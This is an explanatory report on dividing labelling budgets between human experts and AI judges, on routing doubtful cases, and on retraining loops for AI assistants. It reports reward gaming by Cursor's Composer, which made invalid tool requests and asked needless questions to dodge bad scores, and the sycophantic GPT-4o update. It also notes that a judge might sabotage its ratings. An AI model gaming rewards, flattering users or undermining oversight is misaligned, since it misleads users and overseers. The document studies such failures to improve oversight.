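Pure uncertainty selection finds 50 times as many doubtful failures as random choice, so it would score very well on failures found per label. But the 1,000 confident failures would recur undetected in every round. Moving 2,000 labels to random episodes would reduce the number of doubtful failures found by about a fifth, but give an 86% chance of finding at least one confident failure.

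The floor, or minimum number of random labels, depends on the rarest failure the company wants to notice. By the rule of three, if that failure occurs in a share θ of all episodes, about 3/θ random labels give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Here θ is 1 in 1,000, so the floor is 3,000 labels. Because the floor doesn't depend on the size of the budget, a fixed percentage is a poor rule for small budgets. A company that assigns 20% of its 1,000 labels at random has only 200 random labels and could easily miss a fault affecting 1% of its traffic. If the support desk assigns 480 of its 2,400 daily labels at random, it will have 3,360 random labels in a week, enough to notice a fault in about 1 in 1,100 conversations.

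Two or three examples are too few to train on, so the desk should use them to find similar failures. If one of them is a refused repair, staff can search for other conversations about repairs. If 400 of 5,000 such conversations went wrong, labelling 200 at random would find about 16 more failures. The desk could then raise the review rate for repair conversations until the fault is gone.

The floor of randomly chosen conversations loses its value if staff replace the ones that look routine, because confident failures look routine to the judge too.

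### Other failures and their signs

Some episodes are doubtful because the rules are unclear, and more labels won't settle them. When this happens, reviewers disagree far more often on selected episodes than on random ones. The desk can check by having a second person label 100 of each. If agreement is 60% on the selected group and 90% on the random group, the desk should clarify its rules before it buys more labels for the selected kind. Using the U measure helps, because it drops to zero when every copy of the judge rates the case a toss-up.

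Selective labelling also tends to pick outliers, such as garbled text, test messages from engineers, or conversations in a language the company doesn't serve. A rule that seeks out unfamiliar requests, like that of Melo and colleagues, could be especially prone to this. Reviewers will mark many of these episodes "can't tell", and few other conversations will be close to them in the embeddings. Staff can cap the share of the budget that goes to such cases but shouldn't exclude them, because a new kind of customer problem looks like an outlier at first.

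Scoring may cost more than the labels it saves. The support desk's repeated grading costs $5,000 a day, which reduces its labels from 3,000 to about 2,400. To break even, each selected label has to be worth at least 1.25 random ones, a saving of 20%. If selection saved 33%, as on the Reddit posts, the 2,400 labels would be worth about 3,600 random ones. If it saved nothing, as in the tests by Oh and colleagues, the desk would pay $5,000 a day and get less training data. At $86 a label, the same grading would cost only 58 labels, and even a small saving would cover it. Scoring also takes time. Melikidze and colleagues had all 30 models answer every request before selection began, which they acknowledge raised the computing cost.

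Finally, selection skews the training data. In the worked case with 2,000 random labels, about 20% of the labelled episodes are failures, against 0.6% of all traffic. A judge trained on them as they stand will learn that failures are common and start to flag good replies. The desk would notice this on the random floor, where the judge might flag 5% of conversations while staff mark down 0.6%. Weighting each label by 1/p corrects the skew, but makes the result depend heavily on a few labels. A doubtful episode has a 40% chance of being labelled and a weight of 2.5, while a confident one has a 0.2% chance and a weight of 500. Staff would expect to find only two of the 1,000 confident failures, and those two would represent all of them. In one round out of seven, staff would find none.

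## Dividing the budget between AI judges and human experts

Either a member of staff or an AI judge can label each episode the support desk chooses. A human label costs $8 and a judge's score costs one cent, so the weekly budget buys either 21,000 human labels or more than enough scores to cover every conversation. The desk can also split the budget. Having the judge score all 7 million conversations costs $70,000 and leaves enough for 12,250 human labels, while having it score only a tenth of them leaves enough for 20,125.

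The judge makes more mistakes than staff do, and a policy trained on its labels can learn those mistakes. The formulas for correcting a judge's failure count don't prevent this, because they correct an average without identifying which labels are wrong.

### How the best mixture changes with the budget

Mallen and Belrose measured this trade-off on yes-or-no questions built from public language tests, such as whether an answer to a science question is right. The accurate labels were the tests' own answers, and the weak labels came from a half-billion-parameter language model trained on 8,000 accurate labels. They set notional prices of $1 for an accurate label and 10 cents for a weak one, because they had in mind problems where a label costs far more than a real dollar. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the weak labels, followed by the accurate ones.

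Weak labels alone gave the best results with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture was best between $256 and $512, and accurate labels alone were best from $1,024. Weak labels are right often enough to improve the model, so a small budget is best spent on many of them. After enough weak labels the model stops improving, and any remaining money is better spent on accurate ones. A company that can afford enough accurate labels to train the model fully doesn't need weak ones.

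The table gives results averaged over three of the tasks. The label counts follow from each budget and its best share of weak labels.

| Budget | Weak labels | Accurate labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | about 1,220 | about 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

In this average, the best plan at $1,025 still spends 4% of the money on weak labels, so the boundary is not sharp. The boundary also depends on the quality of the weak labels. When a larger model produced them, weak labels alone were good enough over more of the range, and the mixture mattered less.

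Larger models needed fewer labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 accurate labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, while even 1,024 didn't reliably do so for the eight-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten labels, but Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence because OpenAI may have optimised its model or its training service in ways that made the test easy. These results give some support to Shlegeris's suggestion that a few expensive labels could suit very capable models, at least when the task stays the same and the model already has the knowledge.

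The support desk's 21,000 labels are far above the $1,024 line, which suggests using staff alone, but each of these budgets covered a single narrow task. If the desk's assistant moved on to professional work, the desk could afford only about 1,900 labels a week. Spread over 30 unrelated kinds of task, that is about 63 labels each, and weak labels alone did best at that level. The experiment also covered only yes-or-no answers, so a policy that writes replies or acts over many steps may need a different mixture.

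In *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small model on financial and medical tasks with 200 human labels and 800 from GPT-3.5. People labelled the examples the model was least sure of, and GPT-3.5 labelled the rest, with similar human-labelled examples in its prompt. The resulting model did better on all four tasks than one trained on 600 human labels, and on two of them it scored within about 1.3 points of one trained on 1,000 human labels.

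### Sending the doubtful cases to people

*Routing* means accepting the judge's label when its confidence is high and asking a person when it is low. The accuracy of the combined labels is

Q = (1 − r)J + rP,

where r is the share of episodes that go to people, J is the judge's accuracy on the episodes it keeps, and P is people's accuracy on the ones they receive. Routing improves on the judge alone only if people do better than the judge on the routed episodes. They don't have to do better overall.

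Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having AI and human raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by its Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine rated each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with that verdict. The human raters were crowdworkers without special fact-checking skill.

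The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences, 15% of the total, to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing people the evidence the fact-checker had found raised it to 91.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used for scoring, so the gain on new sentences might be a little smaller.

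Most of the remaining errors were in the 1,638 sentences that the fact-checker kept instead of sending to people. About 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes were there. Even if people had rated the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. A company that needs 99% accuracy would have to send people far more sentences or use a better judge.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a different signal to find the judge's mistakes. Their data were pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one, 161,000 from conversations with an AI assistant and 93,000 from summaries of Reddit posts. They worked through a random quarter of each dataset as follows:

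1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair.
2. Engineers train a reward model on those choices.
3. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. They reverse the choices that it contradicts most strongly, and people label the pairs ranked just above those.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, repeated four times each, and on GPT-4o's clearest choices. Then they rank the pairs again.

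After several rounds, the researchers used the last reward model to label the whole dataset and trained a policy on the result. The table compares this method with the other ways of labelling, by win rate against the policy before this training. For the Random column, humans labelled the same number of pairs, chosen at random, and GPT-4o labelled the rest.

| Dataset | Human labels used | GPT-4o alone | Random | Routed | All human |
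|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant conversations | 6% | 49.2% | 52.5% | 58.1% | 55.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 7% | 59.2% | 59.8% | 62.3% | 60.2% |

The routed labels appear to beat a fully human dataset, but the human labels had been altered. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human choices and reversed the choices that didn't match its predictions, 25% for conversations and 20% for summaries. They then treated the corrected choices as the truth and used them to simulate the human labellers. The correction improved the trained policy, but it also removed the kind of human error that is hard for a reward model to learn, so real labellers would probably help the method less.

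In tests that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, repeating the process without any human labels left the reward model at about 75% accuracy. Human labels also made little difference when the researchers neither repeated them in the training data nor dropped GPT-4o mini's doubtful choices, because the many AI labels outweighed the few human ones. With both steps, accuracy reached 87.7% on conversations. A company that mixes AI and human labels therefore has to give the human labels extra weight in training.

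Neither signal reveals a judge's confident mistakes, so the desk still needs its minimum random sample. Xu and colleagues had people check under 0.1% of the pairs, sampled from GPT-4o's clearest choices. Such a check would reveal a general misunderstanding of the task but probably miss a fault affecting one pair in 1,000.

### Why equally accurate agents need different amounts of review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. In each of 750 clinical audits, an agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave one of four verdicts and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician.

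Without clinician review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

The gap exists because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. The AUROC of that confidence was 0.681 for Sonnet 5 and 0.601 for GPT-5.4, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the half of the audits where each agent was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were therefore more often correct, and clinicians spent less of their time confirming verdicts that were already correct.

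Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a clinician gets 90% of reviewed audits right, and set each threshold to reach 81% on a set of development cases, five points above the target. By the formula for Q, if an agent's confidence were useless, clinicians would have to review about 48% of its audits to get from 72.5% to 81%. If its confidence were perfect, they would review only audits the agent had got wrong, and would need to review 9%. The two agents fell between these limits.

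The available thresholds may also explain part of the gap. An agent that states only a few round percentages allows only a few thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five different values, and no threshold short of full review reached the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its own answers better than any other agent did, but it needed 61.9% review because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing agents over a range of targets.

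The clinicians' 90% accuracy is an assumption, since nobody reviewed the audits. Jain and colleagues found that people were less accurate on the cases routed to them than on the whole set, because cases that confuse the judge tend to confuse people too. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target if clinicians had been right on 68% of reviewed audits, but GPT-5.4 needed 81%. The assumption also limits what review can achieve. At a target of 85%, the five-point margin raised the goal to 90%, equal to the clinicians' assumed accuracy, and every agent needed review on more than 90% of its audits.

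### Experts with AI help

AI can also help people label episodes. In *AIANO* (2026), 15 people marked up data for testing search systems, using both a tool with AI help and Label Studio, a standard tool without it. With the AI tool, their median time was six minutes instead of 10, and they found 88% of the relevant material instead of 78%. If the support desk made the same saving, its 500 hours a day would produce 5,000 labels instead of 3,000. But the two tools also differed in other ways, and the crowdworkers whom Schroeder and colleagues tested were no faster with AI suggestions.

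Jain and colleagues showed different groups of people different parts of their fact-checker's output on the doubtful sentences. Only showing the search results together with quotations from the web pages raised accuracy significantly. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower people's accuracy.

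People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, at 84% to 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This is a particular problem for routing, because people receive the cases on which the judge is most often wrong. Showing two opposing arguments avoided the harm but didn't help. At the support desk, the equivalent of showing only the evidence would be to show experts the customer's account and the rule that applies, and hide the judge's verdict.

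The benefit didn't last. By the time the researchers returned to the same pool, the workers had become more practised, and their unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them on the doubtful sentences, and showing them the fact-checker's full output made them less accurate. A company should therefore keep testing whether its assistance helps as its reviewers improve.

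AI systems mislead some reviewers more than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's labels on tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, because they corrected more of its mistakes. The system's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how people treated the next seven, so a few early mistakes may not make reviewers more careful.

AI help can also hide disagreement between reviewers. In a small test reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique narrowed the spread, but reviewers anchoring on it would have that effect. A company that uses agreement between reviewers to measure label quality should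 measure it among reviewers who haven't seen the same AI output.

### Overseers much weaker than the system

All these methods need people who can recognise a good answer, at least with help. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models what happens as the system gets further ahead of its overseer. It treats oversight as a game between the two and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten points in 11 games.

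The overseer's skill at a particular game rises with its general ability only within a certain range. Below that range it can't do the task at all, and above it extra ability makes no difference. The researchers fitted this model to four games played by AI systems, then used it to study *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. At an ability gap of 400 points, the chance that oversight succeeds was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about spotting liars), 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a wargame. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

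The estimates come from games with an opponent trying to win, whereas an assistant answering questions about parcels isn't trying to fool anyone. They are therefore most informative about a system that might deceive its overseers. Even for such a system, the difference between the results for debate and hidden code flaws suggests that the form of oversight matters as much as the gap.

An AI fact-checker was more accurate than crowdworkers overall, but they still added to its accuracy because they were better on its doubtful cases. If the fact-checker improved until it beat them on those cases too, sending the cases to people would lower the quality of the labels, and a larger budget would lower it further. Jain and colleagues still expect people to be necessary, partly because people's preferences define the right answer to some questions, and partly because a capable AI judge might sabotage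 its own ratings. In both cases, human labels would be needed to check the judge, even if they were no longer the best training data.

### Setting the split

The support desk can set its own split from the random floor of 3,360 human labels a week, as follows.

1. **Label the same sample both ways.** The judge scores the 3,360 conversations that staff have labelled, which costs $34. Neither sees the other's verdict. Where they differ, a senior person with more time decides who was right. That person also checks some of the cases where they agree, since both can be wrong.
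2. **Estimate errors by type of conversation.** The desk counts missed failures and false alarms separately, and separates the conversations on which the judge was confident from those on which it wasn't.
3. **Price both.** The price of a human label includes training if the company has to hire. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that new labellers needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy, and that this cost more than the labelling itself. At $47 an hour, that is roughly $11,000 to $23,000 a person. Spread over the 12,500 conversations that a reviewer labels in a year, it adds about $1 to $2 to each $8 label.
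4. **Spend human labels where they prevent the most errors.** Each one costs $8 and prevents a wrong label with a probability equal to the judge's error rate minus the staff's.
5. **Test the rule on fresh cases.** The desk chooses its confidence thresholds on half of the sample and checks them on the other half. When Chatrath and colleagues set thresholds without a safety margin, only 46% of them met their targets convincingly on new cases. With the five-point margin, 95% did.

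Suppose the sample produces the following error rates.

| Conversation | Labelled both ways each week | Judge wrong | Staff wrong | Cost of each error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 2,400 | 1% | 1% | No gain |
| Refund | 720 | 6% | 3% | $267 |
| Dispute over an unclear rule | 240 | 25% | 5% | $40 |

The desk should let the judge label simple questions and have staff label disputes first. If the judge scores 700,000 conversations a week for $7,000, the remaining money pays for about 16,800 human labels on top of the random floor. About 50,000 of the scored conversations will be disputes, so staff can label about a third of them. The desk should leave the judge's labels on the other disputes out of the training data, or at least the labels the judge was unsure about, as Xu and colleagues did with doubtful choices. It can then repeat the human labels in the training data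 so that disputes still count in proportion to their share of traffic.

If the desk shows staff any AI output while they label, it should test whether they copy its mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos on their own, then again while seeing an AI system's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. The desk could plant wrong verdicts in the same way and count how many of them the staff accept.

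The judge's error rates may not carry over to a retrained policy, so the desk should compare the judge's labels with the experts' every round. One week's sample would show a rise in the judge's error rate on refunds from 6% to 12%. A rise from 25% to 30% on disputes would take about three weeks to confirm at 240 labels a week, so after any major update the desk should have both the judge and the experts label extra disputes.

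## Retraining between rounds of expert labels

The support desk's judge can score every conversation, so it can supply most of the signal that trains the assistant. The usual way to do this alternates between the judge and people:

1. Experts label a batch of episodes from the current policy.
2. Engineers train the judge on those labels.
3. They train the policy to raise the judge's scores, and stop when experts find that its work is getting worse.
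4. Experts label a fresh batch from the new policy, and the cycle starts again.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this kind of loop, which researchers call iterated or online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). It lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama among the models trained this way.

### Over-optimization

Suppose staff usually prefer fuller replies, and the judge learns that longer is better. At first, training against the judge turns curt replies into helpful ones, and staff like the results. Later the assistant starts adding paragraphs of apology, and the judge's scores keep rising while the staff's ratings fall. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that people tend to prefer long answers and that judges pick up this bias. It also explains the standard way to see over-optimization,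 from experiments by Gao and colleagues, who plotted the training judge's score next to that of a separate reference judge. The gap between the two curves is the amount of over-optimization.

The judge goes wrong because its labels came from an earlier policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that as training changes a policy, its replies stop resembling the ones the judge learned from. For example, nobody labelled a three-page apology, so the judge was never trained to give one a low score.

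Ackermann and colleagues correct for this without new labels by giving more weight to old labels on replies that the current policy is more likely to produce. On summaries and chatbot conversations, this worked significantly better than standard training. But weighting can't supply labels for kinds of replies missing from the batch, so the desk would still need new labels once the assistant started writing them.

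### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much fresh labels help. They trained a small language model for four rounds. In each round, a much larger model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 requests in place of a human. They then trained a new reward model and trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

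After one round, the true score collapsed below zero once training had moved the policy far enough from its starting point. After four rounds with fresh labels, the score no longer collapsed, though some over-optimization remained under every design tested. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

Of the ways compared for carrying work over from one round to the next, training each judge on the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample of all the labels. Averaging the judges from different rounds was no better than using the newest judge, although with larger judges it came closer to matching training on all the labels.

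Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they started each round from the original policy. When they continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Ye and Benton also found over-optimization hard to reverse, but they usually continued from the latest policy and still got good results. The results may differ because Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps in every round, so over-optimization in one round could carry over into the next.

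The support desk can't simply pool all its labels, because some of them reward replies that follow an old returns policy. It should drop or relabel those labels each time a rule changes. If it restarts training from the original model, it also has to keep enough old labels to reteach the assistant everything it has learned since.

### Short stories and research plans

Ye and Benton tested how few expert labels the loop needs. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. Stronger models played the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each piece and scored it out of 100. The judge and the policy were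 copies of the same model.

For comparison, the researchers trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 expert samples. This raised the average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They measured each method that used fewer expert samples by the share of that gain it recovered.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
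| Judge with the expert's instructions and no feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rewriting the policy's own instructions from feedback | None | 25% |
| Expert feedback in the judge's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on feedback, smaller schedules | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on feedback, largest schedule | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

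For the method in the third row, a strong model read ten examples of the expert's critiques and wrote a scoring guide for the judge. The researchers generated 10 to 20 candidate guides, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and trained the policy against all three together. Every 50 steps, the expert scored 100 new pieces of work. When those scores clearly fell, the researchers collected new feedback and wrote new guides.

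The expert spent most of their effort choosing between guides and checking for over-optimization. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. On the research plans, using the guides did no better than using the judge without any feedback, so the 35% there isn't a gain from the feedback. Putting the expert's full critiques into the judge's instructions as examples generally did worse than using the guides, because the policy over-optimized sooner.

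The researchers fine-tuned the judge to reproduce the expert's whole critique and score, then updated it at fixed intervals on critiques of the latest policy's work. The smallest schedule for the stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update, 500 training steps apart. The largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 at each update. If about 3,000 samples are one-fiftieth of what direct training used, direct training used about 150,000. The 20-fold and 3-fold savings would then mean using about 7,500 and 50,000 critiques, the totals for the smallest and largest schedules after an initial batch and three updates.

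The written critiques mattered more than the scores. When the researchers trained a judge on the scores alone, with as much data as the largest schedule, the policy over-optimized within 200 steps in every round. A judge trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. Experts could therefore leave out the score and only explain what is wrong with a piece of work. This may reduce the saving, because a person takes longer to write a critique than to give a score, while the AI expert produced critiques at no extra labour cost.

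Ye and Benton also tested whether the labelled stories have to come from the current policy. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B against the judge from each round. The judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories, but the later judges agreed with the expert more on stories written after several hundred training steps. Training against the second-round or third-round judge recovered the whole gain, but training against the first-round judge, which had seen only the original policy's stories, did not.

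These results come from two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method, and runs varied significantly across random seeds. No human experts took part. The expert for the research plans also came from the same family of models as the policy and the judge, which might explain why Haiku's unaided judge did so well. People may disagree with a model, and with one another, in ways that are harder for a judge to learn.

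### A schedule for expert labels

The table shows the smallest schedule in working hours. The first column of hours uses the support desk's ten minutes per label, and the second uses the 109 minutes that professional graders took in OpenAI's GDPval study. Written critiques would probably take longer than either.

| Purpose | Labels | Hours at 10 minutes | Hours at 109 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the first judge | 3,000 | 500 | 5,450 |
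| Update the judge | 1,500 | 250 | 2,725 |
| Check for over-optimization once | 100 | 17 | 182 |
| Measure the judge's agreement with the expert | 1,000 | 167 | 1,817 |

The support desk has 3,500 hours a week, which gives it ample time for labelling conversations. It could even run something close to the largest schedule, with 20,000 labels in the first week and 10,000 in each later week. If the assistant did professional work instead, labelling for the first judge would take 11 days. After that, one update and four checks would use 3,452 of each week's 3,500 hours.

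That leaves no time for a separate measurement of agreement or a random floor. The company could draw the 1,500 new episodes at random to serve as the floor, and compare the old judge's scores with the experts' before training on those episodes. This would show how far the old judge had drifted, but not how good the updated judge is.

For training, the judge mainly has to rank different replies to the same request correctly. Ye and Benton therefore had the judge and the expert score several replies to each request, up to 16, subtracted each scorer's average for that request, and correlated the results. They needed about 1,000 samples to measure this correlation cleanly. With only one reply per request, a company can correlate the raw scores, but Ye and Benton warn that this can mislead if a judge consistently favours some kinds of request.

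Agreement between the judge and the expert can't replace the checks, because in some later rounds their scores still correlated while the expert's scores for the policy were falling. A formula that predicted progress from the two sets of scores nearly always overestimated it. Ye and Benton suggest that this is partly because quality can collapse suddenly, for example when a model starts writing incoherent or very long answers.

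A check of 100 labels is large enough when each label is a score out of 100. If scores typically vary by 10 points between stories, the average of 100 labels has a random error of one point, which is small beside a possible gain of 39. The same check would be too small for the desk's pass-or-fail labels, because 100 conversations contain only about two failures. Reliably detecting a doubling of the failure rate would take about 1,100 labels before training and 1,100 after. The desk should therefore have staff give graded scores in the checks, or make each check much larger.

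### The cost of a day's delay

Each day that an improved policy is late costs

episodes a day × the reduction in failure rate × the cost of one failure.

If the next update will remove a quarter of the 12,000 failures a day that more labels could prevent, and each failure costs $2, delaying the update by a day costs $6,000, the price of 750 labels. For the returns fault, which misinforms 1,000 customers a day at up to $10 each, a day's delay costs up to $10,000. These are ordinary running costs, whereas the low-stakes bound covers the worst that could happen during the delay.

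If the desk collected labels for one day instead of seven, the same fault would last about three days instead of nine, saving up to $60,000. A day's 3,000 labels are twice as many as Ye and Benton used for their smallest update, so a daily update is at least plausible, although the desk would have to retrain and test seven times as often.

Waiting for experts can also delay training. A 350-step run with a check every 50 steps needs seven checks. Sixty support reviewers could finish each one in 17 minutes, and 60 professional graders in about three hours. But if the graders only start the next morning, the seven checks add a week, which costs $42,000 at $6,000 a day. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by saving a copy of the policy at each check and continuing to train while the experts work. If the scores have fallen, they go back to the last good copy and lose only computing time.

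### Training on users' reactions

A company could cut the delay further by using its customers' reactions as labels. Cursor, an AI code editor renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), does this with two models. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Composer is an agent that carries out coding tasks, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its retraining.

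OpenAI added a similar signal to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. The company describes this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Model | Users' reactions | Time between updates | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate |
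| Composer | Responses to its work, including its edits | About 5 hours | Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% |
| GPT-4o | Thumbs up or down, alongside other signals | Five major updates in its first year | Test users liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it |

Tab's reward turns a user's reaction into a training signal. In Jain's simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when p is lower.

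The gains suggest that this is mostly what happened. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. Users would get about as much help with a fifth fewer interruptions. But a programmer can accept a suggestion that contains a bug, and the model then gets the same reward as for correct code.

Both models need short cycles because the training method assumes that the data came from the model being updated. Jackson and colleagues add that training on an older model's data raises the risk of over-optimization, which Ackermann and colleagues also describe for judges.

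Composer exploited two mistakes in its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. The reward never discouraged this, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

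The support desk could make the first mistake too, by leaving conversations marked "can't tell" out of the training data. The assistant could then gain by being vague whenever it was likely to be wrong.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they complain when their code doesn't work, while a simulated test only records a high score. They add that the reward must capture what users want. This is easier in coding, where a user often finds out within the hour whether an edit was any good.

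Longer tasks weaken this advantage. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone looks. Feedback would then be rarer, though it would cover a finished result. A single reward for a long run also doesn't show which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes adding a short hint at the faulty step, such as a list of available tools. The hint changes what the model would do there, and engineers train the model to act that way without it. The support desk could try this with its labels, because its reviewers mark the first wrong message and give a reason.

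### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later explained that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

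The update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations, though none of those the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares them with the rest, people liked the update. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return each day.

Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. Either way, the testers' judgement proved a better guide than the users' ratings.

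OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided that the update was a failure. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version is much faster than retraining, so a company should always keep one ready, but this only helps if the old version is sound. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the version the company had just restored.

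Customers' ratings could mislead the support desk in the same way. A customer who receives a refund that the rules don't allow will probably give the conversation a thumbs-up. If the desk trains on ratings, it should compare them with careful labels, as it does with any AI judge's scores. Before each full release, it could give the new policy to a small group of customers and have staff label 3,000 of their conversations, chosen at random, without seeing the ratings. If the ratings have gone up and the staff's scores have gone down, the policy is over-optimized. The check takes the staff a day, so by the earlier estimate it costs about $6,000 in delay plus $24,000 for the labels.

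## Whether expert review can keep pace with deployment

The support desk needs 500 hours of review a day. A company whose AI agents complete millions of tasks a day needs far more. It has to find out whether enough qualified reviewers exist, whether it can pay them, and whether they are allowed to see the work.

### The number of reviewers

If N is the number of episodes in a day, the number of people a labelling plan requires is

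reviewers = N × f × m × r / w,

where f is the labelled fraction, m the minutes one label takes, r the number of people who rate each episode, and w the minutes a reviewer works in a day.

Suppose a company's agents run 10 million episodes a day, the company labels 0.1% of them, and each label takes 45 minutes. Labelling those 10,000 episodes takes 7,500 hours, so the company needs 1,250 reviewers working six hours a day. If ten people rate every episode, it needs 12,500. Agents also run at weekends, so if reviewers work five days a week, the company needs 1,750 of them even with one rating per episode.

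At the $47 an hour used earlier for professional graders, 1,250 reviewers cost about $350,000 a day and 12,500 cost $3.5 million. Few companies would want ten raters per episode, since one is usually a better use of a training budget.

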